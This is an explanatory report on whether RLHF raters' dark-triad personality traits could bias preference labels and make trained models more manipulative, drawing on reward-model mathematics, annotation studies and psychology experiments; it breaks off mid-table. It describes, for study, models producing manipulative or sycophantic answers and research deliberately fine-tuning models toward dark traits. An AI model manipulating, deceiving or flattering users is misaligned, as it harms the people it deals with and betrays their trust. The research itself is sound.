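# Do the personality traits of human raters shift RLHF feedback and the behaviour models learn?

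## How ratings train a model, and why raters' personalities came into question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate as better. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. Developers use many of these preference labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers have trained versions of ChatGPT and Claude with RLHF since 2022, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025).

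Discussions of rater bias often concern nationality, culture and language, and less often personality. Psychologists call narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy the dark triad. These traits roughly involve self-importance, manipulation and callousness, respectively. If raters who score high on them reward answers that manipulate or deceive, the trained model might do more of both. Or the rating instructions or other raters' labels might prevent this effect.

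### One pair of answers, from rater to model

*The Company You Keep* (2026) studies how models respond to users who describe dark-triad conduct. In each of its 192 prompts, the user describes an act, justifies it and asks for approval. For example, a user might say he wants his business partner to sell him her share of the firm before she hears that a buyer is interested, add that she would do the same to him, and ask whether this isn't just being strategic.

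The language model writes two answers. Answer A tells the user that hiding the offer would deceive his partner and might lead to a lawsuit, and offers to draft an open proposal. Answer B drafts a message that exploits the partner's worries about debt to get her to sign this week. Answer B is malevolent output, meaning an answer that manipulates, deceives, demeans or harms people, or helps the user do so.

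According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual record of a rater's choice between two answers contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. It has no field for the rater's reasons or identity.

Next comes the reward model. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

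P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Training starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose A leads B by one point. The penalty is 0.31 if a rater picks A and 1.31 if a rater picks B. The label for B also pulls on the score gap about 2.7 times as hard, because the pull is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. Unexpected labels therefore still affect the scores. If 80 of 100 raters choose A, the opposing pulls balance when A leads by 1.39 points, which corresponds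 to an 80% probability for A.

A reward model trained on many pairs can score unrated answers to prompts that no rater has seen. Developers then use it to train the language model itself, called the "policy" in this role. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty normally keeps the policy close to the model it started from. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the original odds of A against B by exp((rA − rB)/β). With the gap of 1.39 points between rA and rB, the odds of A rise fourfold when β is 1 and sixteenfold when β is 0.5. Real training stops short of this ideal, but under a weak penalty the policy can still become far more one-sided than the raters were.

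Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known method of this kind, fits the policy straight to the labels and relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Many raters, one reward function

The calculation above treated 100 raters as one person who picks A 80% of the time, which is the normal practice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes the classical approach as assuming that all annotators share a single hidden reward function, and contrasts this with a model in which each type of person has its own. *MiCRo* (2025) cites earlier work in which a single function systematically failed to fit the preferences of a varied population. It instead uses a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation, with weights that depend on the prompt.

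Pooling ratings can hide differences between raters, including any that stem from personality. Suppose every rater in one group of 100 has an 80% chance of choosing an honest answer over a manipulative one. In a second group of 100, 75 raters choose the honest answer 95% of the time and the other 25 choose it only 35% of the time. Both groups produce 80 votes for honesty on average, and the fitted scores come out the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues. When raters differ and the data contain only pairwise choices, no finite dataset can identify the hidden distribution of preferences. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers.

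An ordinary preference dataset could therefore contain labels from a minority of raters who favour manipulation, and an analyst with only the pooled pairs could not detect them. Recording who gave each label would help a good deal. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* investigates whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's choices, which requires each choice to be linked to the person who made it.

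Raters can disagree without any of them having a bad character. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, that a longer answer may look more helpful, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that labels reflect. It does not list personality, but personality may influence some of the listed factors, since a callous rater and a kind one could well disagree about values.

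### Who supplies the feedback

Human raters are typically crowd workers. Lodoen and Orchard, drawing on earlier research, report that half of OpenAI's crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and that Anthropic's were largely white. Companies screen these workers. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it chose raters who often agreed with each other (76% of the time). Anthropic chose people who wrote well, expecting them to judge well too, and saw 63% agreement.

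Neither filter tests for personality. Selecting for agreement probably removes some people with noticeably odd tastes, whatever the cause, but it would not remove a rater who privately likes the manipulative answer and knows which one the employer wants.

By 2026, crowd workers are one of several sources of feedback. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers, which are programs that check whether an answer is correct. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on the verdicts of AI judges, which are language models that compare answers, sometimes against written rules. Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such rules.

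Users may also supply ratings. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two responses and asks for a preference, and they presume that OpenAI uses the answer to train a future reward model. If they are right, vanity could influence these ratings much more easily than those of contract raters, who work from guidelines, because users are judging replies to their own messages and have only their own taste to go by.

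It is hard for outsiders to tell how much each of these sources contributes to any particular 2026 model. As AI judges take over comparisons, any individual rater's personality should have less influence, but human ratings are still used. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, for example, tests its method on real human preference data. An AI judge is also usually a model that developers have already trained on human preferences, so a rater's taste could reach a new model indirectly. When the judge follows written rules, the personalities of the few people who write them may matter more than those of the many raters.

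### Where the question was posed

Concern about raters' personalities grew out of earlier concern about dictators. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argued that leaders with very strong dark traits had helped cause some of history's worst catastrophes, and that such people could do even more harm with advanced technology. They were writing about people in power, not paid raters, but they mentioned in passing that AI systems might inherit some of such leaders' values or habits, for instance a readiness to make threats and carry them out.

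David Althaus returned to the subject with two co-authors, Chi and Clare, in *What is malevolence?*, posted on 23 October 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Most of the post covers how to define and measure dark traits and how common they are. The questions about RLHF come near the end, in a long list of possible research topics. They ask to what extent human feedback selects for or against malevolent output, whether malevolent traits in RLHF raters should cause concern, and whether any intervention could reduce the harm. In a separate entry, they ask how dark traits are distributed in particular groups, including RLHF raters, politicians, AI developers and the leaders of influential organisations.

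The post is meant as a starting point and does not answer these questions. It also raises the possibility of a "sign flip", an error that inverts the reward signal and could train a model towards the answers that raters liked least. The model might then seem malevolent even if none of the raters were, so malevolent behaviour alone is not evidence about the people who rated it.

### The traits and their measurement

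To study the question, researchers have to measure each rater's traits, and they usually use the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which Jones and Paulhus published in 2014. It has 27 statements, nine for each trait. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and the score for a trait is the average over its nine statements. The definitions below follow Althaus and Baumann.

| Trait | What it involves | An SD3 statement, paraphrased |
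|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance, a strong need for admiration, little empathy | Other people see me as a born leader |
| Machiavellianism | Manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, indifference to morality | It is smart to store up information for later use against people |
| Psychopathy | Boldness, callousness, impulsiveness, lack of guilt, antisocial behaviour | Anyone who crosses me ends up sorry |

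The traits overlap only partly. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) distinguishes Machiavellians, who plan ahead, build a reputation and form coalitions, from people high in psychopathy, who are markedly impulsive. A Machiavellian rater might admire answer B above for its craft, while a rater high in psychopathy might be indifferent to the partner's loss and choose whichever answer was more useful to the user. Narcissism might show up mostly as a liking for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. These are conjectures, but they are a reason to analyse the three scores separately before adding them up.

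Some researchers do support adding the trait scores together. Dark traits, including sadism and spitefulness, tend to rise and fall together. Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a single general factor, D, underlies them. They defined D as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, even when this harms others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. Medical Xpress' *Psychologists define the 'dark core of personality'* (2018) quotes a researcher who suggests using a person's D to assess how likely they are to reoffend. D has its own questionnaires, the shortest of which is much shorter than the SD3. *What is malevolence?* cautions that D does not fully capture any individual trait, and recommends looking at both D and the individual traits.

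SD3 and D scores are continuous, and neither is a diagnosis. The diagnostic criteria for narcissistic personality disorder reproduced in *What is malevolence?* require at least five of nine symptoms, along with distress or impairment. The SD3 instead gives everyone a score between 1 and 5. Someone at 3.1 differs very little from someone at 2.9, and labels such as "psychopath" depend on fairly arbitrary cut-off points. Mild tendencies are common. Althaus and Baumann give the example of people who flatter their superiors. High scores are less common but not rare, and respondents can fake low ones.

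Researchers also give the SD3 to language models, which can cause confusion. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) compared models' scores with those of 7,863 people from ten studies, and found that the models typically scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism than on psychopathy. *Assessing the nature of large language models*, which tested systems from 2023, found nearly all narcissism scores above the human average and raised the possibility that self-centred social media text in the training data was responsible. These scores describe a model's answers to a questionnaire, but they cannot show whether raters, social media or anything else in training produced those answers.

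### From trait to behaviour in three links

A rater's personality can change a model only if it changes the labels the rater gives, those labels change the reward model, and the reward model changes the policy's behaviour.

For personality to affect labels, raters with different SD3 scores would have to choose differently when they see the same pairs of responses under the same instructions. The trait effect is the change in labels that goes with a change in trait score, other things equal. It has to be separated from the instruction effect, which is the change in labels that comes from telling raters to reward something else. For example, a rater with a high Machiavellianism score who is told to reject manipulative answers may well do so because they want to keep the job.

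The difference in labels would have to persist when all the raters' labels are pooled to train the reward model, which depends largely on whether the unusual labels are consistent. Raters who click at random shrink the gap between two answers towards zero but do not reverse it. Raters who reliably prefer manipulative answers can reverse it where the other raters are nearly evenly split. They also give the reward model a pattern that it can extend to new prompts.

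A reward model that gives manipulative answers higher scores can affect behaviour only if the model being trained produces such answers during training. The penalty for moving away from the starting model and the developer's other safety training must also be weak enough to let those answers become more common.

A short search found no study that measures raters' dark traits, collects their preference labels and trains a model on those labels, though this is only weak evidence that none exists. The closest study it found, *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), examined people and models but not raters. The first part measured dark traits in a human sample using the Short Dark Triad questionnaire (SD3), and found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than either was to narcissism. The second part deliberately fine-tuned models towards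 dark traits, then gave the models the SD3.

Fine-tuning models towards narcissism raised their scores for both narcissism and psychopathy. The base models averaged 2.65 on narcissism and 2.16 on psychopathy, while the fine-tuned models reached 3.69 and 3.36. Psychopathy rose slightly more than narcissism, even though the training did not target it. Nobody has shown that preference labels have the same effect, but if they do, raters who merely liked vain answers could shift a model in ways that their own personality scores would not predict.

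## Annotation studies: do raters' dispositions predict their labels?

Researchers who collect labels on text sometimes also measure the annotators' empathy, values or personality. Their results give a rough idea of how large a trait effect might be in RLHF, but their annotators rated harm, toxicity or social meaning, whereas RLHF raters usually choose between two answers. None of these studies measured the dark triad, D, or honesty-humility, a trait of sincerity and lack of greed on which people high in dark traits usually score low. The closest substitutes are low empathy and low concern for protecting others, which resemble the callousness in psychopathy. In one study, annotators with lower empathy judged racist posts more mildly, but most effects of personality on labels are small and do not appear in every dataset.

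### Ratings of harm from AI

In the study closest to the question, *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts to an AI, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children). Participants imagined that the AI would give a helpful and accurate reply, and rated each prompt by their own values. After excluding eight people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 15,000 ratings from 100 people.

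A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and the researchers picked 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of that range. Because most of the prompts were borderline and raters were invited to use their own values, personality was more likely to affect the labels than it would have been under a company's guidelines.

Before rating anything, participants answered 60 questions about their values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. These produced 21 scores, which Li and colleagues reduced to three with factor analysis, a method that groups scores that rise and fall together:

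- **Factor 1** is high in people who value power and authority more than benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare.
- **Factor 2** combines empathy with concern about harm and fairness, imagination and familiarity with AI.
- **Factor 3** sets tradition, authority and purity against pleasure and stimulation.

Factor 1 is the closest of these to a dark trait, but an obedient person who respects the police could score high on it without being manipulative. The researchers call the factors only weakly interpretable.

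They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that here gave each prompt its own baseline, so that it compared people's ratings of the same prompt. The predictors were the three psychological factors and ten demographic variables. Li and colleagues count ten of the 13 as significant, which would leave three that were not, but they name four (race, importance of religion, income and sexual orientation). The strongest predictors they name are demographic variables rather than psychological factors. People who used social media more or had encountered more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

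Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings. Including interactions between traits, such as education strengthening the influence of factor 2, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or self-harm, explained 27%. Li and colleagues argue that the design limits what traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between prompts. This is fair, since the prompts range from harmless to criminal and sensible people will rate those differently whatever their traits.

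Traits might also change which kinds of harm people take seriously. In a model that let traits interact with prompt content, people higher on factor 1 reacted less to child harm and to matters of justice and fairness, but more to sexual content. This pattern could fit a conventional authoritarian as well as a callous person. The effects are tiny. When factor 1 was one standard deviation higher, the effect of child harm on the harm rating was 0.033 standard deviations smaller, or about one point out of 100 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points.

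Even these modest results may overstate the effect of personality. The trait model gives a separate baseline to each prompt but not to each person, so it treats the 15,000 ratings as nearly independent evidence about traits. But only 100 people supplied those ratings, and each person's empathy score is the same for all 150 prompts. If stable differences between people make up a tenth of the variance that remains after accounting for prompts, the model's standard errors for traits should be about four times larger, and many effects that look significant might not be.

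Chance can also inflate the variance explained. Thirteen randomly generated traits would on average account for about 13% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. If those differences make up a sixth of all the variance in the ratings, the random traits would explain about 2% of it, close to what the actual traits explained.

The same data contain better evidence that people differ in stable ways. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when the examples showed the whole group's average ratings. People evidently have rating habits that carry over across prompts, and the questionnaires capture little of them. Some of this may only be how people use the scale, though, since someone who never rates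 above 60 is easier to predict whatever their values are.

### Giving each annotator a baseline

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) applied a stricter model to four existing datasets of online comments rated for hate, offensiveness or toxicity. The model gives each comment and each annotator a separate baseline, so repeated ratings from one habitually harsh annotator are not treated as independent evidence. It also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. They tested up to 5,264 effects at once, including interactions between annotators' characteristics and features of the text, and counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

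In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic remained a predictor on its own. One was POPQUORN (262 annotators), where an earlier analysis had found that demographics mattered. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the annotator baselines may explain the difference. The lack of such baselines in the PluriHarms trait model is therefore a practical concern as well as a theoretical one.

Some characteristics still mattered in combination. Older annotators in POPQUORN responded more to hateful words than younger ones. In the other dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

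The result most relevant to dark traits comes from D3CODE, a dataset with 4,309 annotators from several countries. It includes their scores on moral foundations, a set of basic moral concerns that includes care. People score high on care if they think it very important to protect the vulnerable from harm. Maurer and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves and fitted the model to each. Care predicted toxicity ratings in both halves, and it was the only characteristic to do so by itself. Only about half of all surviving effects appeared in both.

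For the fourth dataset, CTDP, the researchers analysed three subsets covering about 16% of the data. Only two annotator characteristics were retained in all three: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These are attitudes to a particular comment rather than general dispositions. They also measure much the same judgement as the toxicity rating, since a person who has just rated a comment as toxic will probably also want it removed. The result therefore doesn't show that specific attitudes matter more than dispositions. Only D3CODE, among the four datasets, measured moral foundations, and no single dataset has been used to compare specific attitudes with general moral concern.

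The model may have dropped some real effects. With thousands of candidate effects and heavy shrinkage, it could easily miss a weak effect of personality. However, the results do show that age, sex and similar characteristics do not reliably predict ratings across datasets, and that their effects often depend on the text.

### Empathy, altruism and racist posts

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured empathy directly in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In their first study, 641 American crowd workers rated 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. The workers then completed seven attitude scales, including a four-item empathy scale and a two-item altruism scale.

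More empathetic workers rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive and more racist, with a correlation of 0.29 for each. For altruism, the correlations were 0.38 with offensiveness and 0.44 with racism. Workers one standard deviation lower in empathy therefore rated the posts about 0.29 standard deviations lower on average, and empathy accounted for about 8% of the variance in workers' average ratings. This 8% is not comparable with the 2.3% from PluriHarms, which is a share of the variance in individual ratings of very different prompts.

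Neither trait correlated significantly with ratings of the other ten posts. Empathetic workers therefore seem to have reacted to posts that demean people, rather than finding everything more offensive. This is what one would expect if callousness has the opposite effect.

Politics complicates this. The two altruism items ask how much a person values social justice and equality, and in the US these words carry political associations. Altruism had a correlation of −0.52 with conservatism. The published correlations are enough to estimate what remains when politics is held constant:

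| Trait or belief | Correlation with racism ratings of anti-Black posts | Correlation with conservatism | Estimated correlation with racism ratings, holding politics constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.26 |
| Altruism | 0.44 | −0.52 | 0.28 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.70 | −0.41 |

Holding politics constant reduces altruism's correlation with the ratings by over a third but barely changes empathy's. Women scored higher on empathy and rated these posts as more racist, but empathy's correlation is still about 0.25 in a similar estimate that holds sex constant. Racist beliefs predicted the ratings better than either trait, which is unsurprising because the posts were about race.

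The second study did not replicate the result for empathy. When 173 workers rated 571 posts, with six workers per post, neither empathy nor altruism significantly predicted ratings of anti-Black posts. This was a weaker test, because Sap and colleagues had cut each scale to one question and the 113 anti-Black posts received fewer than 700 ratings, about four per worker. Even racist beliefs had only small effects there. So the best direct evidence for an effect of empathy comes from ratings of five posts, all about one kind of prejudice.

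Sap and colleagues also tested whether Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, agreed more with some annotators than with others. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Even a clear difference would not have shown that racist annotators caused it, since a detector that misses subtle racism for technical reasons would also agree more with people who overlook it.

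### The Big Five

Studies of general personality usually measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness matters most here, because people high in dark traits tend to be disagreeable. In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) gave a ten-question Big Five test to 543 people from the UK and the US. Each person read 50 comments from Instagram, YouTube or Reddit and marked which of ten social dimensions, such as trust, support, power or conflict, they saw in each comment. They could also choose "other" or "none".

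The correlations between personality and labels were small. People higher in openness were somewhat more likely to see an exchange of knowledge, and more conscientious people were somewhat more likely to see support. The researchers do not mention agreeableness among their examples. They used a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance as the number of tests grows. If they corrected for all 60 combinations of five traits and 12 labels, only correlations of about 0.14 or more would pass, so smaller effects could have gone undetected. In their regression models, the platform a comment came from mattered more than anything about the annotator.

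This is weak evidence about malevolent output, because recognising that a comment expresses power is different from approving of it. Two people with opposite characters could agree that a comment is a threat. The study does suggest that broad personality traits have little influence on how people describe ordinary conversation.

### Inconsistent raters and permissive raters

A correlation between a dark trait and lenient ratings could also come from carelessness. An impulsive rater high in psychopathy might skim a prompt and miss what is wrong with it. This rater would look callous in the data even without a stable preference for harmful answers.

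Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, show how common unstable ratings are. They searched two datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, one annotator rated an exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. In PluriHarms, the typical annotator was inconsistent on about 37% of similar pairs. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

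The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms were also more lenient. Their harm ratings averaged 13.2 points lower than those of the more consistent annotators, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

They interpret this as a bias introduced by unstable judgements. But leniency might also partly cause the inconsistency. A strict annotator who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points, while a lenient one who uses the middle of the scale does. If so, filtering out inconsistent annotators would remove some who are sincerely more permissive, along with those who are guessing.

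The filter would also do little about a rater who consistently prefers manipulation, since that person would pass any consistency check. Removing inconsistent raters could even increase the influence of a consistent callous minority, because it would make up a larger share of the remaining raters.

Personality does not seem to explain much of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables accounted for little or none of it, although they could not rule out small effects. PluriHarms has no dark-trait scores, so its data can't be used to test whether psychopathy makes raters careless.

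Showing raters some items twice would help to separate preference from carelessness. If people high in psychopathy choose the manipulative answer again a week later, they probably prefer it, but carelessness is more likely if their choices change. Repeated items would also let researchers estimate how much noise in the labels hides a real effect. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and a preference is 0.30, the trait questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75 and the labels have a reliability of 0.50. Noise would then reduce the observed correlation to about 0.18 (0.30 × √(0.75 × 0.50)).

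Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "supportive". Both are consistent, but they disagree because they are answering different questions. A Machiavellian rater who rewards a manipulative draft may likewise think that "helpful" means "gets the user what they want", in which case clearer guidelines might be enough to change their ratings.

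### Direction and confounding

All of these studies measured people once and looked for associations, so the direction of influence is uncertain. Adult personality is fairly stable, so a few ratings are unlikely to change it, but they could change how people answer a questionnaire. Workers in the first study by Sap and colleagues read racist posts before they answered questions about empathy and social justice. Those who had just condemned the posts might have wanted their answers to seem consistent with that. Li and colleagues asked participants 60 questions about morals and values, then gave them a two-minute break before they rated the prompts. The questions may have put participants in a moral frame of mind that affected their ratings.

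Age, sex and politics can also confound the link between traits and labels. Men and younger people tend to score higher on dark traits, and in PluriHarms men also gave lower harm ratings. A study that compared psychopathy scores with harm ratings and ignored sex could therefore find a correlation even if psychopathy made no difference. The effect of politics is harder to predict because it depends on the content. Liberals gave lower harm ratings than conservatives in PluriHarms, but in a study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts.

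Statistical adjustment can remove some of this confounding, but it can also remove part of the effect of interest. For example, the correlation of 0.29 between empathy and racism ratings falls to about 0.14 when racist beliefs are held constant. The lower figure is the better estimate if upbringing shapes both empathy and racial attitudes. But a lack of empathy may instead make people more open to racist beliefs, which then lead them to excuse racist posts. In that case, the adjustment removes part of empathy's effect. The correlations are the same under both explanations, so we cannot tell from them which is right.

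### From rating harm to choosing an answer

A rater who gives low harm ratings may still choose the same answers as everyone else, because general leniency cancels out in a comparison. In the earlier example of the user who wants to buy out his business partner before she hears about an offer, a strict rater might give the honest answer a harm score of 20 and the manipulative one a score of 80, while a lenient rater gives them 5 and 65. Both raters score the honest answer as 60 points less harmful.

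For this reason, the overall effects of traits in PluriHarms are weak evidence about preference labels, as is the 13-point gap between consistent and inconsistent annotators. That gap can change whether a prompt near the cut-off is labelled harmful, but if it applied equally to two answers, it would not change which one a rater prefers. Traits can alter comparisons only if they affect some kinds of content more than others, and in PluriHarms the interactions between traits and content were very small. The first study by Sap and colleagues is more suggestive, because empathy was associated with harsher ratings of anti-Black posts but not of posts with swearing. Less empathetic raters might therefore choose a racist reply over a merely vulgar one more often than more empathetic raters would.

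A harm rating also doesn't measure how much the rater cares about the harm. Suppose two raters agree that the manipulative answer is two units more useful to the user than the honest one and three units more harmful. A rater who gives usefulness and harm equal weight prefers the honest answer by one unit, while a rater who gives harm half as much weight as usefulness prefers the manipulative answer by half a unit. Someone high in Machiavellianism might recognise manipulation very well and reward it anyway, and researchers who collected only harm ratings would see nothing unusual about that rater.

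## Psychology experiments: do people high in dark traits approve of dark conduct?

A rater who recognises a manipulative answer and rewards it anyway might like manipulation, might not mind it, or might benefit from it. Psychologists have studied all three possibilities, though mostly by asking participants to judge people, fictional characters and moral dilemmas. Their results suggest that people high in dark traits object less to bad conduct than others do, but usually still prefer good conduct.

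### Three reasons to reward a bad answer

The similarity hypothesis is that people reward what resembles them. The indifference hypothesis is that people high in dark traits give harm less weight, so they choose between answers based on other qualities. The self-interest hypothesis is that they reward whatever flatters or serves them.

These make different predictions about how raters will judge the two answers to the user who wants to buy out his business partner. Answer A is the honest proposal, and answer B is the message that exploits her debts. The table shows the predicted differences between a rater high in dark traits and an average rater.

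| Hypothesis | B gets the user a better deal than A | B gets the user nothing extra | The rater is the user, and one answer flatters them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Leans towards B | Leans towards B | No special liking for flattery |
| Indifference | Leans towards B | Prefers A, but less strongly | No special liking for flattery |
| Self-interest | No difference, since the rater gains nothing | No difference | Leans towards the flattering answer |

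Pairs in which manipulation brings no advantage are the most informative, because only a rater who likes manipulation for its own sake would choose the manipulative response. The hypotheses can also be true together. For example, a narcissistic rater might both enjoy flattery and be indifferent to harm.

### Similarity: disliking dark traits less

In *Is Personality Pathology Ego-Syntonic?*, Sharpe, Sleep and colleagues (2023) asked whether people like their own harmful or troublesome traits. A trait is ego-syntonic if the person who has it views it favourably and as part of who they are. The participants were 401 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

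The researchers used a 100-item version of the PID-5 rather than the SD3. The PID-5 is a questionnaire that covers five broad kinds of troublesome trait. The closest to the dark triad is antagonism, which combines manipulativeness, deceitfulness and grandiosity. Participants also rated how much they liked 15 specific traits in themselves and in others, from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like).

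Sharpe's *Is Personality Pathology Ego-Syntonic?* (2022), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports the correlations. People who scored higher on antagonism liked it more in themselves (r = 0.49). Liking a trait in other people is closer to what a rater does, and its correlation with having the trait ranged from 0.24 to 0.50 across the five kinds of trait.

These correlations are moderate to large, but they show only that high scorers like the traits more than low scorers do. Sharpe therefore compared people who scored at least one standard deviation above average on a trait with everyone else. For most traits, the high scorers still disliked the trait, but less than everyone else did. *What is malevolence?* likewise reports that even the high scorers' ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

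An earlier study by Joanna Lamkin and colleagues, which did measure the dark triad, had a similar result. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that among the 417 college students who took part, those who scored high on dark traits viewed those traits more favourably. These students rated the traits closer to neutral than the average person did, but still not as likeable.

Some of the correlations in the thesis are hard to explain by similarity. People high in psychoticism, which involves unusual beliefs and perceptions, liked every kind of troublesome trait in others more than average, including ones unlike their own. This looks more like general tolerance, or a habit of giving higher ratings. But similarity probably plays some part. When Sharpe compared the 15 specific traits, the median correlation between having a trait and liking it in others was 0.26, compared with 0.14 for liking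 traits of a different kind.

Careless answers could also produce such correlations. Most people score low on deceitfulness and dislike it, so someone who clicks at random will seem unusually deceitful and unusually fond of deceit. Sharpe removed about a third of participants for inattentive or invalid responses, mostly because they failed to write a coherent answer to a short prompt. This should have reduced the problem, but similar studies with looser checks may overstate the correlation.

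A rater who dislikes manipulation less than average can label some answers differently and still usually prefer honest ones. Suppose an average rater scores an honest answer 4.5 points above a manipulative one, and a rater high in antagonism scores it 3 points above. If these points work like reward scores in the Bradley-Terry model, the average rater picks the manipulative answer about 1% of the time and the antagonistic rater about 5%. Both would rarely choose the manipulative answer unless it was also better in some other way.

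*Even highly antagonistic people find immoral peers physically unattractive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that came closer to comparing good and bad conduct. William Hart and colleagues had 710 students read a fictitious politician's interview answers. Half read answers that made him seem humble and fair, and half read answers that made him seem arrogant, selfish and manipulative. More antagonistic students judged the immoral politician less harshly and felt more similar to him, but they still preferred the moral one.

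The students also rated a photograph of the politician. Antagonistic students, like the others, found him less attractive when he seemed immoral. Hart argues that antagonistic students can tell right from wrong but soften some judgements to avoid condemning themselves. He has not yet tested this explanation directly. If he is right, antagonistic raters might be less lenient towards a chatbot, because criticising a machine's answer is less personal. They might still be lenient if the user in the conversation has done something that they would also do.

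Fiction may be an exception. *Do Dark Personalities Prefer Dark Characters?* surveyed 1,805 North Americans and argues that some people like villains because they share the villains' immoral outlook. PsyPost's *Individuals with dark traits have a heightened connection* reports that people high in antagonistic traits were more likely to admire antiheroes and, to a lesser extent, villains. People high in psychopathy or sadism were especially likely to admire villains.

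A manipulative acquaintance can hurt someone who likes them. A rater is more like a reader who admires a fictional villain, because answer B threatens the business partner, not the rater. Studies of how much people like manipulative acquaintances could therefore underestimate how much they would like a manipulative answer. Dark tastes might also affect labels for stories and role-play more than labels for advice, but an entertaining villain is not necessarily malevolent output.

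Antagonistic raters may also misjudge what other people want. Sharpe asked participants how much they thought others liked each trait in other people, and more antagonistic participants tended to think others liked antagonism more (r = 0.24). An antagonistic rater who tries to ignore their own taste and choose the answer most users would prefer could therefore still reward manipulation.

### Indifference: accepting harm when it pays

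People can dislike manipulation and still value its results. Sharpe cites an earlier study in which more antagonistic people saw more benefits in being antagonistic (r = 0.51), particularly at work, though they also saw it as causing them problems.

The human study in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* tests indifference more directly, because the researchers gave people the SD3 and observed their choices. They recruited 318 people through Prolific, 277 of whom had complete data for the main analysis. Participants filled in an empathy questionnaire, responded to 20 moral dilemmas and played a deception game, among other tasks.

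In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a greater good. In the other ten, the benefit was too small to justify the harm on any common moral view. In three of the deception game's six rounds, participants could lie to another player to earn more money at that player's expense. In the other three, telling the truth helped the other player and cost the participant little or nothing.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's trait scores from these measures using LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Each coefficient below is the change in the predicted trait score when a measure is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

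| Measure | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
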